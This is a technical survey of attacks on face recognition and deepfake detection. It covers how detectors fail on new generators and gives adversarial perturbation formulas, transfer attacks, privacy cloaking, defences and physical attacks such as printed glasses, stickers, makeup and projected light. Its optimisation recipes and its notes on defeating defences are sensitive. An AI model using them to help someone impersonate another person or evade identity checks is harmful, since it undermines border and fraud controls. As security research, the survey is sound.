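A morph in a genuine passport passes every part of this test. The applicant submitted the blended picture before the state signed the data, so the hash is correct, the signature is valid, and the chip and the printed page show the same face. The signature only guarantees that the portrait has not changed since the state stored it. A swapped portrait accepted at the application desk would pass for the same reason.

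The test also requires a chip and a device that reads it. Many remote checks use only a photograph of the document, with no signature to verify, so they must rely on signs of forgery in the picture.

### What the software leaves behind

A pasted face and the picture around it have different histories. They may differ in sharpness, noise, colour or compression, and the differences meet at the edge of the mask. Detectors can learn this pattern without ever seeing a swap. Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2026), in *TwinD*, take a genuine video frame, make a copy with slightly different colour and sharpness, and blend the two through a round mask. At a distance d from its centre, a mask of radius ρ has the weight

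M = 2^(−(d/ρ)⁸)

The weight is 0.89 at 80% of the radius, 0.5 at the radius, and 0.05 at 120%. The image therefore changes from one version to the other within a narrow ring, much as a swapped image changes from the pasted face to the real neck and hair. The two versions are otherwise the same, so a network has to learn the traces of blending to tell the blend from the original.

Most recent generators work on a compressed description of the image, which a decoder then turns into pixels. Whatever the image shows, the decoder leaves faint regular patterns in its fine detail (the high spatial frequencies). To train a detector on these patterns, Yermakov and colleagues compress and decode a genuine frame, then put the original pixels back in random patches. The person and expression stay the same, so only the decoder's patterns mark the frame as altered. Noise and shrinking weaken these patterns,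 and printing and scanning probably do too.

Video gives a detector cues from movement and pulse that a passport photograph cannot provide. Even if each generated frame is convincing, the skin may flicker or the features may drift slightly from one frame to the next. Each heartbeat also changes the colour of the skin by an amount that people cannot see but a camera can record. *PulseGuard* (2026) analyses how such signals develop over time in talking faces.

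The inner face may also not match its surroundings. A program that replaces only the area between the eyebrows and the chin leaves the other person's hair, ears and outline in place. Li and colleagues noticed this in the output of four older methods, which all kept the contour of the target's face. *DeepFake Detection Based on the Discrepancy Between the Face and its Context* (2020) uses this mismatch to detect swaps. In principle, a detector can estimate one identity from the inner face and another from its surroundings, and flag the image if they differ. The cue is weaker when a swap also changes the outline, and absent when one generator has produced the whole head.

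### Detectors and unfamiliar generators

Researchers usually report how well a detector separates fakes from genuine videos as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC, or AUC). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine video, so guessing gives 50%.

Most detectors of face manipulation are trained on FaceForensics++, a 2019 collection that contains only blended fakes. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on videos from recent generators. They used seven video generators to imitate 271 genuine five-second clips of one person speaking, which produced 2,420 fakes. Four commercial generators worked from written descriptions, and three open ones both from descriptions and from the first frame of the genuine clip. The nine detectors had reached an AUROC of 75.6% to 94.3% on Celeb-DF++,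 a 2025 collection of swapped and talking faces. On the new clips, their AUROC was 44.0% to 69.7%, and the detector that had scored 94.3% scored 49.8%.

The averages don't show how much results differ between generators. One detector scored 92.9% on clips from an open generator but 26.7% on clips from a commercial one. A score so far below 50% means the detector generally rated the fakes as more genuine than the real videos.

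People did no better, recognising 52.6% of the new fakes and 76.0% of the genuine clips in 232 sessions with an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly technical students. They had recognised 74.5% of the fakes in Celeb-DF++. They labelled only 25.2% of one generator's clips as fake, close to the 24.0% of genuine clips they mislabelled. Three detectors scored between 79.5% and 83.8% on that generator, so software could find traces in its fakes that people could not see.

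Retraining a detector on newer data can improve it, but the effect is unpredictable. Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a single open generator and tested it on different kinds of scene. Its mean AUROC rose from 76.0% to 82.3%. It reached at least 93.1% on three of the four commercial generators, but scored 69.9% on the fourth, slightly less than before. Training on clips from a second generator instead left the mean almost unchanged at 76.6%, and using clips from a third lowered it to 72.3%.

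*SynthForensics* (2026) reports more encouraging results from retraining. After additional training on its synthetic videos, almost all detectors reached 96% to 99% on its main test set and 87% to 97% on two sets built from other kinds of real footage. This shows that the learned traces carry over to new people and cameras. Videos from a new generator are a harder test, which *PulseGuard* approximates by leaving one of seven generators out of training at a time. The AUC of its pulse-based detector on the omitted generator averaged 75.4% and ranged from 56.7% to 86.3%. The largest drop, from 93.7% to 73.0%, was for the generator that had been easiest to detect when it was included in training, so a strong trace may be specific to one generator.

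Yermakov and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with 15 published detectors on 19 collections from 2019 to 2026. The best earlier face detector averaged 96.2% on ten collections of blended fakes, but none exceeded 78.1% on five collections in which every frame was wholly generated. Detectors designed for AI-generated images in general did worse still on those five, with 73.8% at best. The researchers then trained one network on different mixtures of fakes:

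| Fakes used in training | AUROC on blended fakes | AUROC on wholly generated fakes |
|---|---|---|
| FaceForensics++ only | 96.6% | 70.9% |
| Blended copies of genuine frames only | 97.2% | 73.4% |
| Decoded copies of genuine frames only | 64.9% | 91.4% |
| Both kinds of copy | 96.1% | 94.6% |
| Both kinds of copy and FaceForensics++ | 97.9% | 95.3% |

Detectors that learn one kind of trace are poor at finding the other, which explains why detectors with excellent records failed on the new generators. The version of TwinD that combines three training runs averaged 95.6% over 17 generators absent from its training data, with a lowest score of 88.8%. TwinD and *DF26* share two authors, and clips from *DF26* are among the test material, but none of the 19 collections was used for training. The improvement therefore looks real, and it is larger than any from retraining on one new generator.

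It still depends partly on a lucky choice of decoder. When the researchers tried four other decoders in place of the one that had produced the decoded copies, the average over the 17 generators fell by 3.3 to 6.2 points. One of them lowered the result on a single generator by up to 27.5 points, and no decoder was best for every generator.

A detector with an AUROC of 95.6% would also be less reliable in use than that figure suggests. If the scores of genuine and fake videos follow bell curves of equal width, its equal error rate is about 11%. When an operator allows one false alarm per hundred genuine videos, the detector misses about 47% of the fakes. At three per thousand, the false-alarm rate at which NIST tabulates missed morphs, it misses about 63%. The assumption about the curves is crude, but for the best detector in *DF26* it predicts an equal error rate of 35.8%, and the measured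 rate was 35.9%.

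## Small computed changes to digital images

An adversarial perturbation changes each pixel value in a picture slightly, in a direction that the attacker computes from a face recognition network. Unlike a face swap, it keeps the original face. The altered picture looks the same or faintly grainy to a person, but its embedding can move far enough to turn a rejection into a match, or a match into a rejection. The attacker has to control the image file, which is possible with a portrait uploaded for an application, a photograph posted online or a frame inserted between the camera and the recognition system. A pattern that someone wears must also work under different lighting and camera angles.

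### Searching for the right change

Let x be the photograph, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and d the list of changes. As before, f is the network that computes embeddings and S is the cosine similarity. An impersonator who has a photograph t of the target looks for the d that solves

maximise S(f(x + d), f(t)), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every i

The bound e is the largest change allowed in any one pixel value. It only approximates the requirement that people should not notice the changes, because the same change is more visible on a smooth cheek than in hair.

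Someone who wants to evade recognition minimises S(f(x + d), f(r)) instead, where r is a picture of that same person. *AuraMask* points out that once the two embeddings are at right angles, the similarity is 0, already well below any normal threshold, but the search continues towards −1 and spoils the picture for no benefit. Minimising the absolute value of S avoids this.

To find out which way to move each pixel value, the attacker computes the gradient g, which lists, for each pixel value, the rate at which S rises as that value increases. Software computes the whole list in a single backward pass through the network. Engineers use the same calculation in training, but to adjust the network's weights rather than the picture.

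The simplest attack takes one step, d = e · sign(g), which moves every value by the full amount in whichever direction raises the similarity. The projected gradient method takes many smaller steps:

dₙ₊₁ = clip(dₙ + a · sign(gₙ), −e, e)

Here gₙ is the gradient at the current picture x + dₙ, and a is a step size smaller than e. The clip operation is the projection, which cuts any change larger than e back to e. For evasion the plus sign becomes a minus. If r is x itself, the similarity starts at its maximum of 1, where the gradient is zero, so the search must begin from a small random change. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* prints e in place of the step size a, which would let a single step reach the limit.

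### Why tiny changes add up

A colour image of 112 by 112 pixels has 112 × 112 × 3 = 37,632 values. Suppose that e is 8/255, or about 0.031, and that the slopes have an average absolute size of 0.0005. If the network were linear, one full step would raise the similarity by

ΔS ≈ e · Σ|gᵢ| = 0.0314 × 37,632 × 0.0005 ≈ 0.59

An impostor who started at a similarity of 0.05 would reach 0.64, well above the strictest ArcFace limit of 0.38. Each value contributes only about 0.000016, but all the contributions raise the similarity. Random noise of the same strength would have little effect, because about half of its changes would lower the similarity. If all the slopes were equal in size, such noise would typically change the similarity by about 0.003, some 200 times less than the computed changes would.

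These numbers are only illustrative. Because real networks are not linear, the slopes change as the picture changes, and the estimate for a full step can be badly wrong. The projected method therefore takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

### Access, queries and transfer

The calculation requires the network's weights. Having them is called white-box access, which is realistic for the many recognition networks that researchers have published but not for a border agency's matcher. An attacker with black-box access can at most submit pictures and read the results.

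If the system returns a similarity score, an attacker can estimate slopes without the weights by submitting the picture twice, the second time with a small pattern added, and seeing whether the score rises or falls. Each pair of submissions measures the slope in only one of 37,632 directions, so practical attacks search a much smaller set of smooth patterns. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) used about 10,000 scores from an ArcFace network to design a forehead patch. A reply of "match" or "no match" reveals less than a score, and a limit on attempts makes a long search impractical. Such limits do not stop every attack that uses queries. *Breaking High Confidence* (2026) reports success rates of up to 63.5% against Amazon's face comparison service, though it used reconstructed faces rather than small changes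 to a photograph.

The other black-box method, called transfer, needs no queries. The attacker computes the perturbation on a network they have, called the surrogate, and relies on it also working against the unknown network. Transfer works because networks trained to distinguish faces tend to respond to similar features, so their slopes partly agree. In the linear example, if 60% of the surrogate's slopes have the right sign for the unknown network and 40% have the wrong one, the net effect is a fifth of the full shift, or about 0.12. That may not be enough to cross a threshold, but it is about 40 times the effect of random noise.

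*LowKey* (Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues, 2021) tested how well perturbations computed against one network worked against another, using eight networks. The researchers perturbed the stored photographs of 100 people, searched them with the same network or a different one, and counted how often the right person was among the 50 closest matches. Without perturbation the rate was about 97%. It fell below 1% when the two networks were the same, and to between 1.5% and 53% when they differed. Perturbations transferred better between networks with similar architectures or the same training objective.

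Using several surrogates at once made the attack considerably more effective. A perturbation computed on four of the networks together left only 2.4% to 4.2% of searches successful on the other four. However, all eight were trained on the same photographs, and an attacker can't count on a commercial matcher sharing its training data with the surrogates.

### Results against current matchers

Parlayıcı and colleagues found that most published tests skip the alignment step, and measured how much difference this makes. They took perturbed files that reduced recognition when the network received the whole photograph, and passed them through detection, alignment and cropping. The perturbations came from four older surrogate networks, and the matchers included three recent ones that had not been used to compute the perturbations.

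The first attack could change each pixel by at most 16/255 of the full intensity range. On whole photographs, it evaded recent matchers in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the matcher. After alignment, it succeeded in 0.6% to 5.9% of cases. The perturbation was a fine pattern tuned to the exact points the software samples when it shrinks the picture. On one older network, moving those points by half a pixel of the small image lowered the success rate by 55.5 percentage points. A second attack, which made larger, smoother changes concentrated on the face, lost at most 3.5 percentage points in the same test.

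An attacker can recover much of the lost success by including alignment in the gradient calculation. The table gives evasion rates after realistic processing, with and without alignment in that calculation.

| Perturbation | Alignment in the calculation | ResNet-50 | MobileFaceNet | ResNet-100 | Face++ | Amazon Rekognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bound everywhere | No | 0.6% | 5.9% | 0.7% | 13.1% | 8% |
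| Same bound everywhere | Yes | 38.6% | 62.2% | 42.0% | 56.6% | 54% |
| Concentrated on the face | No | 25.8% | 73.1% | 20.5% | 61.6% | 18% |
| Concentrated on the face | Yes | 81.6% | 97.5% | 78.4% | 88.9% | 74% |

The first three matchers are research networks, and the last two are commercial services. Parlayıcı and colleagues set the research matchers and Face++ to an FMR of 1% and used Amazon's documented match threshold for Rekognition. They had only about 100 photographs for each commercial service, so those figures are uncertain by up to about ten points either way. To count as evasion, an altered picture had to stop matching the photograph it was made from. A real system would usually hold a different photograph, which would be less similar even before the alteration, so evasion may be easier in practice than the table suggests.

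Skipping face alignment in tests can also understate an attack's success. TIP-IM, a 2021 method whose own tests used aligned faces, succeeded in 17.8% of cases on whole photographs and 42.9% after alignment. Testing without alignment therefore ranked it too low among the published methods.

The size of the bound matters as much as the processing. On four older networks, the first attack succeeded after alignment in about 0.5% of cases with a bound of 8/255, 37% with 16/255 and 91% with 32/255. Changes within the 8/255 bound, which gave a shift of 0.59 in the linear example, almost never evaded an unknown network. Attacks with high reported success usually make larger changes, which people can see more easily.

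Success rates for impersonation are lower and less certain. *Adv-TGD* (2026) reports that an earlier noise-based method transfers to four older matchers with an average success rate of 41.4%, ranging from about 13% on one network to 64% on another. But unaltered photographs also matched the target in 4.3% of cases on average, and in 13.6% on one combination of network and data. This suggests that the thresholds were as lenient as those criticised by Parlayıcı and colleagues. When they corrected the thresholds for two other impersonation methods, success fell to about 14%, at an FMR ten times the level allowed at a border gate. They also could not reproduce the published success rate of 75.8% for one of these methods. Their own runs reached 31.6% even before the correction.

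*Flux-Guard* (2026) tested impersonation on two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, but reported average confidence scores. These do not show how many pictures passed the threshold, so the results are hard to compare with the others.

An altered picture can achieve impersonation without evasion. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Zhou and others that a picture altered to match the target may still match the attacker. In the idealised geometry used earlier for morphs, a picture whose embedding lies midway between those of two people has a similarity of 0.71 to each. A perturbation could in principle move the embedding of one person's photograph to that midpoint, so that the photograph matches both people.

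### Cloaking one's own photographs

Some people use perturbations to protect themselves from companies that collect photographs from the web to build face search engines, usually without giving the people pictured a say. A cloak is a perturbation that someone adds to their own pictures before publishing them, so that the collected references do not match later, unaltered pictures from a street camera or a stranger's phone. The person changes the reference but has no control over the probe.

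Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, made the idea widely known. Their software picks a photograph x_T of someone very different and solves

minimise distance(f(x_T), f(x + d)), with visible change(d) < ρ

The cloaked picture still looks like its owner, but its embedding moves towards the stranger's. The method sets a limit, ρ, on a measure of visible difference instead of limiting the change to each pixel. Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They acknowledged that the method depends on cloaking most of a person's online pictures, including those that friends and employers post.

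LowKey, from Cherepanova and colleagues, uses several surrogate models, includes alignment in the calculation and penalises visible change. Cherepanova and colleagues compared it with Fawkes, and report that their Amazon test included a million pictures of other people, whereas the earlier test of commercial services used a gallery of only 50 pictures. The table shows how often each service still recognised the cloaked people.

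| Service and measure | Unaltered photographs | Cloaked with Fawkes | Cloaked with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, among 50 closest | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

The middle row matters most for police searches, in which an officer may look through a list of candidates, and it shows that Fawkes offered almost no protection.

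A cloak can also disrupt training if a company trains its network on the cloaked pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), perturbations of at most 8/255 reduced a network's accuracy on the protected people to 8%. Newer cloaks still give far from complete protection against ready-made networks. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) tested an existing method, AdvCloak, with cloaks computed on one ArcFace network. Averaged over six matchers, the cloaks kept the right person out of first place in 65.7% of searches and out of the first five in 54.6%.

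### Later networks and old cloaks

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) argues that better cloaks cannot solve the problem, because a user has to choose a cloak before publishing a picture. The company that collects the picture can keep it for years and try any network that appears later. The cloak fails if even one of those networks resists it.

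Their experiments used pictures of 530 celebrities and averaged each result over 20 people who cloaked all their published photographs. An ordinary network misidentified cloaked people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. The researchers then ran the public cloaking tools on other people's pictures and trained the network to give the cloaked and plain versions similar embeddings. After that, it misidentified cloaked people no more often than anyone else.

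Even a company that knows nothing about cloaks can defeat them by waiting for newer face recognition networks. An updated version of Fawkes from April 2021 caused errors in every search on the network it targeted, but failed against MagFace, a network published a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a network that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built by adapting CLIP, a general image model, to faces. They concede that someone could compute a new cloak for that network too. However, the new cloak would not protect pictures that a company had already collected. When they cloaked half of a person's photographs with the old Fawkes and half with the new one, the error rate on the network targeted by the new version was only 6%.

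One uncloaked photograph in the collection undid much of the protection. Most adults already have uncloaked pictures online, and a company could use only those posted before the first cloaking tools came out.

The experiments were simpler than real collection from the web because the pictures were clean, correctly labelled and already aligned, and only one person at a time used a cloak. These conditions affect the exact error rates more than the argument about timing. A stronger reply to that argument is that protection need not last forever. *AuraMask* describes the purpose of such methods as evading or obstructing surveillance, or buying time. A temporary cloak could defeat a stalker who searches once with today's software, but it offers little protection against a company that keeps its archive.

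Few people use cloaks regularly. According to *AuraMask*, Fawkes had nearly a million downloads soon after its release, but the visible traces it left put people off using it on pictures they wanted to share.

The argument about timing also applies to criminals, because a perturbed passport photograph stays on the chip until the passport expires. The holder cannot change it when a border agency replaces its matcher.

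### Training, cleaning and detecting

Adversarial training uses perturbed pictures to train the matcher itself. At each step the software searches for the change that does most harm to the current network, then adjusts the weights w to reduce that harm:

minimise over w the average of max L(w, x + d), with |dᵢ| ≤ e

L is the training error, and the maximum is over all allowed changes d. The inner search uses the projected gradient method again. If it takes ten steps, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual. This is also harder than what Radiya-Dixit and colleagues did, because they trained their network on fixed cloaks, whereas here the attack changes whenever the network does.

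According to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*, this kind of training has made ArcFace and CosFace networks more robust but often less accurate on ordinary pictures. It also protects poorly against types of attack not used in the training. The loss of accuracy is a serious drawback at a border gate, where nearly all travellers are honest, because a less accurate network rejects more of them if the operator keeps the FMR fixed.

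Radiya-Dixit and colleagues reduced this loss of accuracy by using two networks. Their system tried the more accurate network first and used the robust one only if the best match had low similarity, which happened for fewer than 2% of ordinary pictures. This design suits searches for people trying to evade recognition. A gate meant to stop impersonators would have to require both networks to accept, because a second chance to match would help the attacker.

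Purification cleans the picture before it reaches the matcher, which stays unchanged. Early versions used compression, blurring or cropping. Newer ones add random noise to the picture and then remove it with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the perturbation along with the noise. Adding more noise removes more of the perturbation, but probably also more of the detail that distinguishes one face from another. The many denoising steps also require a lot of computation, which is why *NADD* (2026) calls existing methods impractical for large-scale use.

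General-purpose cleaning can fail even against an attack that was not designed to withstand it. *AEGIS* (2025) applied 49 transformations, including compression, denoising and face restoration, to protective perturbations on three-dimensional avatars. The most effective transformation restored recognition to only 15% for the method's less conspicuous variant, at an FMR of 0.1%.

A detector flags pictures in which it finds a perturbation. It may be a separate classifier that examines either the pixels or the values inside the recognition network. Many such detectors were developed for object recognition, where the categories are fixed, and they often fail on faces, where new people keep appearing. FaceGuard, one of the systems covered by the 2025 survey, purifies only the pictures it flags, so most genuine ones reach the matcher unchanged.

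Detection can be very accurate when the defender has the attacker's software. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a classifier on plain and cloaked pictures of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. For both Fawkes and LowKey, it found 99.8% of the cloaked pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were cloaked. The share of flagged pictures that were cloaked would be much lower in a collection where few pictures are altered, as with morphs among passport applications.

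### Attackers who know the defence

All these defences can look better than they are if researchers test them only with attacks that predate them. For example, Cherepanova and colleagues found that blurring pictures slightly before recognition defeated perturbations computed without blur. When they included the blur in the gradient calculation, the new perturbations worked despite it.

The same approach works against more elaborate defences. Attackers have defeated diffusion purification by computing the gradient through the entire chain of denoising steps, according to *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026). The long chain uses a great deal of memory, so they process it in segments. If a defence makes random changes, an attacker can average the gradient over many random draws. Against a detector, the attacker adds its suspicion score D to the objective:

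maximise S(f(x + d), f(t)) − λ · D(x + d)

The weight λ sets how much similarity the attacker gives up to make the image look less suspicious. A detector that finds every perturbation made without this term may miss most of those made with it.

Some defences block the calculation of slopes without making the matcher more robust. If a system rounds every pixel value to one of eight levels, a tiny change in a value almost always leaves the rounded result the same, so the computed slope is zero and the projected gradient method has no direction to follow. Larger changes still alter the embedding, and an attacker can find them by ignoring the rounding when computing slopes, or by using a surrogate. Parlayıcı and colleagues cite studies from 2018 and 2020 in which attacks adapted in this way broke defences that had passed their own authors' tests.

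Assuming that an attacker knows the defence is reasonable even though a border agency does not publish its software, because the agency has to choose a defence first and may keep it for years while attackers adapt. In cloaking, by contrast, the person who perturbs the picture has to commit first. Attackers can also practise on published networks, as the transfer results show. A test with an uninformed attacker still shows how well a defence handles existing attacks, but only a test with an informed attacker can show how much protection remains once the defence is known.

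## Computed patterns on glasses, stickers and makeup

An attacker in front of a camera cannot edit the picture it takes but can change their own appearance. Researchers have printed computed patterns on spectacle frames and stickers, painted them on skin and projected them onto faces as light. They call these physical adversarial examples. The attacker computes the pattern in much the same way as for an image file, but it must still work after printing and when the angle and light change. These attacks count as presentation attacks, although most of the face in front of the camera is the attacker's own and alive.

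### What changes in front of a camera

Printing destroys the faint changes that fool face recognition in an image file. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues computed perturbations that changed each pixel of a face by an average of 1.7 levels on a scale of 0 to 255. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, about 13 times as much.

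A physical attack therefore uses strong colours in a small region. If x is the photograph, p the pattern, and M a mask that is 1 inside the region and 0 outside it, the altered picture is

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · p

In the earlier linear example, changing all 37,632 values of a picture by 0.031 raised the similarity by 0.59. Sharif and colleagues' spectacle frames covered about 6.5% of the picture. In the example, that would be about 2,450 values, and changing each by 0.5 would raise the similarity by about 0.61. A linear estimate is unreliable for such large changes, but it shows how a stronger change in colour can make up for a smaller area.

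The attacker also doesn't know exactly how the head will be turned or lit. For impersonation, the search becomes

maximise average over t of S(f(t(x, p)), f(target)) − a · TV(p) − b · NPS(p)

Here t places the pattern on the face and then randomly shifts, rotates, resizes or brightens the picture. TV penalises rough patterns and NPS penalises unprintable colours, with weights a and b. For evasion, the attacker minimises the similarity to their own reference and adds the penalties instead of subtracting them.

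Averaging over transformations favours patterns that work in many conditions. Suppose one pattern raises the similarity by 0.6 when the wearer faces the camera but lowers it by 0.1 when they turn slightly, and another raises it by 0.35 in both poses. The averages are 0.25 and 0.35, so the search selects the second pattern, even though it is weaker from the front. *AdvHat* (Komkov and Petiushko, 2019) also simulated how a paper sticker bends around a hat. Face3DAdv, a later method described in *Face De-Identification* (2026), renders the whole face in three dimensions under different viewpoints and lighting.

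The smoothness term is the total variation of the pattern, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV(p) = Σ √((pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (pᵢ,ⱼ − pᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

A fine chequerboard has a higher total variation than a few broad patches of colour. Cameras record the broad patches more faithfully, and people find them less odd.

To determine which colours were printable, Sharif and colleagues photographed a printed palette and reduced it to 30 representative colours. A pixel's non-printability score is the product of its distances from these colours, so it is zero if the pixel exactly matches any of them. NPS(p) is the sum of these scores over the pattern. Komkov and Petiushko left this term out because it made no difference in their experiments.

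### The eyeglass frames of 2016

Sharif and colleagues tested their printed frames on three of the four researchers: a white man of 41 (A), a South Asian woman of 24 (B) and a Middle Eastern man of 24 (C). They adapted a published face network to make two matchers, one that chose among ten people and another that chose among 143. They trained both to recognise the three wearers and had full access to both.

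They took 30 to 50 photographs of each wearer in each of five sessions, in a room without outside windows. The wearers stood at a fixed distance, kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly. They computed the patterns from the first session's photographs, which were taken without the frames. In the other four sessions, each wearer attempted evasion and impersonation against both matchers.

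Evasion succeeded if the matcher identified the wearer as someone else. It succeeded against the 143-person matcher in every photograph of all three wearers. Against the ten-person matcher, it succeeded in 100% of A's photographs and 97% of B's. It failed in all of C's until he wore larger frames that covered 10% of the picture, which raised the success rate to 80%. C was the only wearer whose training photographs showed him in glasses, and the researchers suspect that the matcher had learned to associate glasses with him.

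The researchers chose the impersonation targets at random. The table shows the share of photographs in which the matcher ranked the target first and the share in which the target's probability also exceeded a threshold.

| Matcher | Wearer and target | Target ranked first | Also above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people | A as Milla Jovovich | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Ten people | B as C | 88.0% | 75.0% |
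| Ten people | C as Clive Owen (larger frames) | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A as John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B as Colin Powell | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C as Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |

At these thresholds the matchers accepted about 92% of genuine photographs. Four of the six impersonations worked often enough to be a threat, and two failed completely. The results show that printed patterns can work, but the rates don't apply at a border gate, because choosing the most likely of ten known people is a much coarser decision than accepting or rejecting a pair of embeddings at an FMR of 0.1%.

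The experiment on an unknown matcher was entirely digital. Sharif and colleagues trained the commercial service Face++ on the same ten people, drew coloured frames onto photographs, and improved the frames using only the service's replies. All four impersonations succeeded, after an average of 25 to 134 queries each.

The researchers also did not test whether bystanders would notice the frames. They returned to this in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2018), which adds such requirements to the search as further terms. According to *Face De-Identification*, their later method learned from pictures of real glasses to produce more ordinary-looking frames.

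### Hats, makeup and projected light

Komkov and Petiushko printed a sticker for each of ten people aged 5 to 36, who wore it on a hat pulled down to the eyes. They computed the stickers using the same ArcFace network that they attacked. With the sticker, the similarity between a person and their own reference fell below 0.2 for all but one of the ten. This is below 0.24, the loosest ArcFace limit in *HYDRO*, although limits differ between versions of the network. The similarity dropped by more than 0.5 for everyone except two children under ten, whose similarity was lower to begin with.

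Four of the ten repeated the test in eleven combinations of head position and lighting. The stickers still worked, but less well when the wearer leaned back and less of the sticker was visible. They also lowered similarity on other networks, but by less.

Many of the stickers resembled raised eyebrows, which Komkov and Petiushko relate to the importance of eyebrows in human face recognition. The forehead patch of Kaznacheev and colleagues fits that explanation. Its effect almost disappeared when they trimmed the lower edge, just above the eyebrows, but changed little when they trimmed the top.

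A computed pattern can also be applied as makeup, without any removable object. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021), software chose a natural-looking design and a makeup artist helped apply it. The face recognition system identified participants in 47.6% of frames with no makeup, 33.7% with random makeup and 1.2% with the computed makeup. The system therefore missed participants in more than half of the frames even when they wore no makeup.

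An attacker can also project a computed pattern onto the face instead of printing or painting it. Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, tested this with 50 people in a room with fixed lighting. They set every matcher to a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%. Of 25 people who tried to impersonate the actor Rowan Atkinson, 23 succeeded against one known network, 21 against another and 15 against a commercial matcher whose workings the researchers did not know. In the evasion test, all ten participants succeeded against each known network and seven against the commercial matcher.

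Each impersonation attempt lasted about 30 seconds and counted as a success if a single frame scored above the threshold. The results depend on this generous definition, and a system that takes only a few pictures would give the attacker fewer chances. Attempts failed when strong room light overpowered the projection, or when the pattern covered so much of the face that the software could not detect a face.

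### Recent tests on people

Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed ten people indoors and outdoors wearing the team's printed forehead patch. ArcFace, whose scores were used to design the patch, misidentified the wearers in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the set of strangers' photographs. FaceNet, which was not used in the design, misidentified them in 92% to 99%.

In digital tests, the computed patch defeated ArcFace in 80.7% of cases and FaceNet, which it was not computed against, in 86.4%. As a control, pasting a piece of a stranger's forehead onto the same photographs defeated ArcFace in 5.7% of cases and FaceNet in 68.2%. This suggests that the patch did better on FaceNet because that network was easy to mislead with any forehead that looked like someone else's, rather than because the attack transferred remarkably well. The computed pattern made far more difference to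 ArcFace.

The widest recent test used face paint. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Camouflage*, searched for simple stripes and chevrons that would work on any face. They first used an image generator to simulate the paint on existing photographs. They then painted 20 people and took 1,120 photographs, with and without a pattern, in five poses and at two distances. The table shows how often each of five matchers failed to recognise a person, and the average for all ten matchers tested.

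| Matcher | Computed pattern, simulated | Random pattern, real faces | Computed pattern, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet (trained on VGGFace2) | 83.8% | 9.2% | 51.3% |
| IResNet50 | 69.0% | 4.3% | 19.9% |
| IResNet100 | 88.3% | 1.6% | 5.0% |
| TransFace | 50.3% | 2.9% | 9.3% |
| EdgeFace | 55.8% | 1.6% | 5.6% |
| Average of all ten | 73.8% | 5.1% | 19.8% |

The simulation greatly overstated the attack, and results on older networks such as FaceNet are weak evidence about newer ones. Part of the gap between the simulation and the test with real paint comes from the photographs. The simulation started from varied pictures from a public collection, whereas the real portraits were sharp and evenly lit, and the researchers took all of each person's pictures on the same day. Each person was therefore very similar to their own reference, and the paint often lowered that similarity without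 taking it below the threshold. With a ten-year-old passport photograph as the reference, the same loss of similarity could cause more failed matches.

In *From Pixels to Reality*, Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues (2026) tested evasion on a commercial camera whose workings they could not inspect. They computed patterns using three published networks, and five volunteers held a phone displaying the patterns near their mouths. Each version of the attack had 125 trials. The camera failed to name the right person in 56% of trials when the patterns were computed with a smoothness term and 48% when they were computed without it. For three earlier methods, the failure rate was 24% to 28%. Leonenkova and colleagues argue that displaying the pattern on a screen makes the smoothness term unnecessary, but their attack succeeded more often with it. The camera still recognised the volunteers when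 the phone showed a plain or random image, so the phone alone did not explain the failures.

### Unknown systems with attack detection

There is much more evidence that these attacks work against one known network in a laboratory than against a complete system. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) cites 26 works that tested attacks in the laboratory and only four that used complete systems, such as phones and payment apps. In the laboratory, researchers usually take the wearer's photograph themselves and pass it to a matcher, which skips any presentation attack detection (PAD).

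An impersonator attacking a deployed system has to fool a recognition network they probably cannot inspect, and *Adv-TGD* still describes consistently high success across matchers as difficult to achieve. The same attempt also has to pass PAD. If 60% of attempts matched and half of those also passed PAD, the overall success rate, or IAPAR, would be 30%.

It is unclear how often computed patterns pass PAD. Spectacle frames leave most of the skin uncovered, so they may pass a check for pulse or blinking, though a check for paper texture might detect them. In *ProjAttacker*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) state that earlier physical attacks frequently fail liveness detection, and they propose projected light partly because it leaves the face uncovered. Nguyen and colleagues also suspected that PAD designed for fixed objects would be inadequate against light, but had not tested this.

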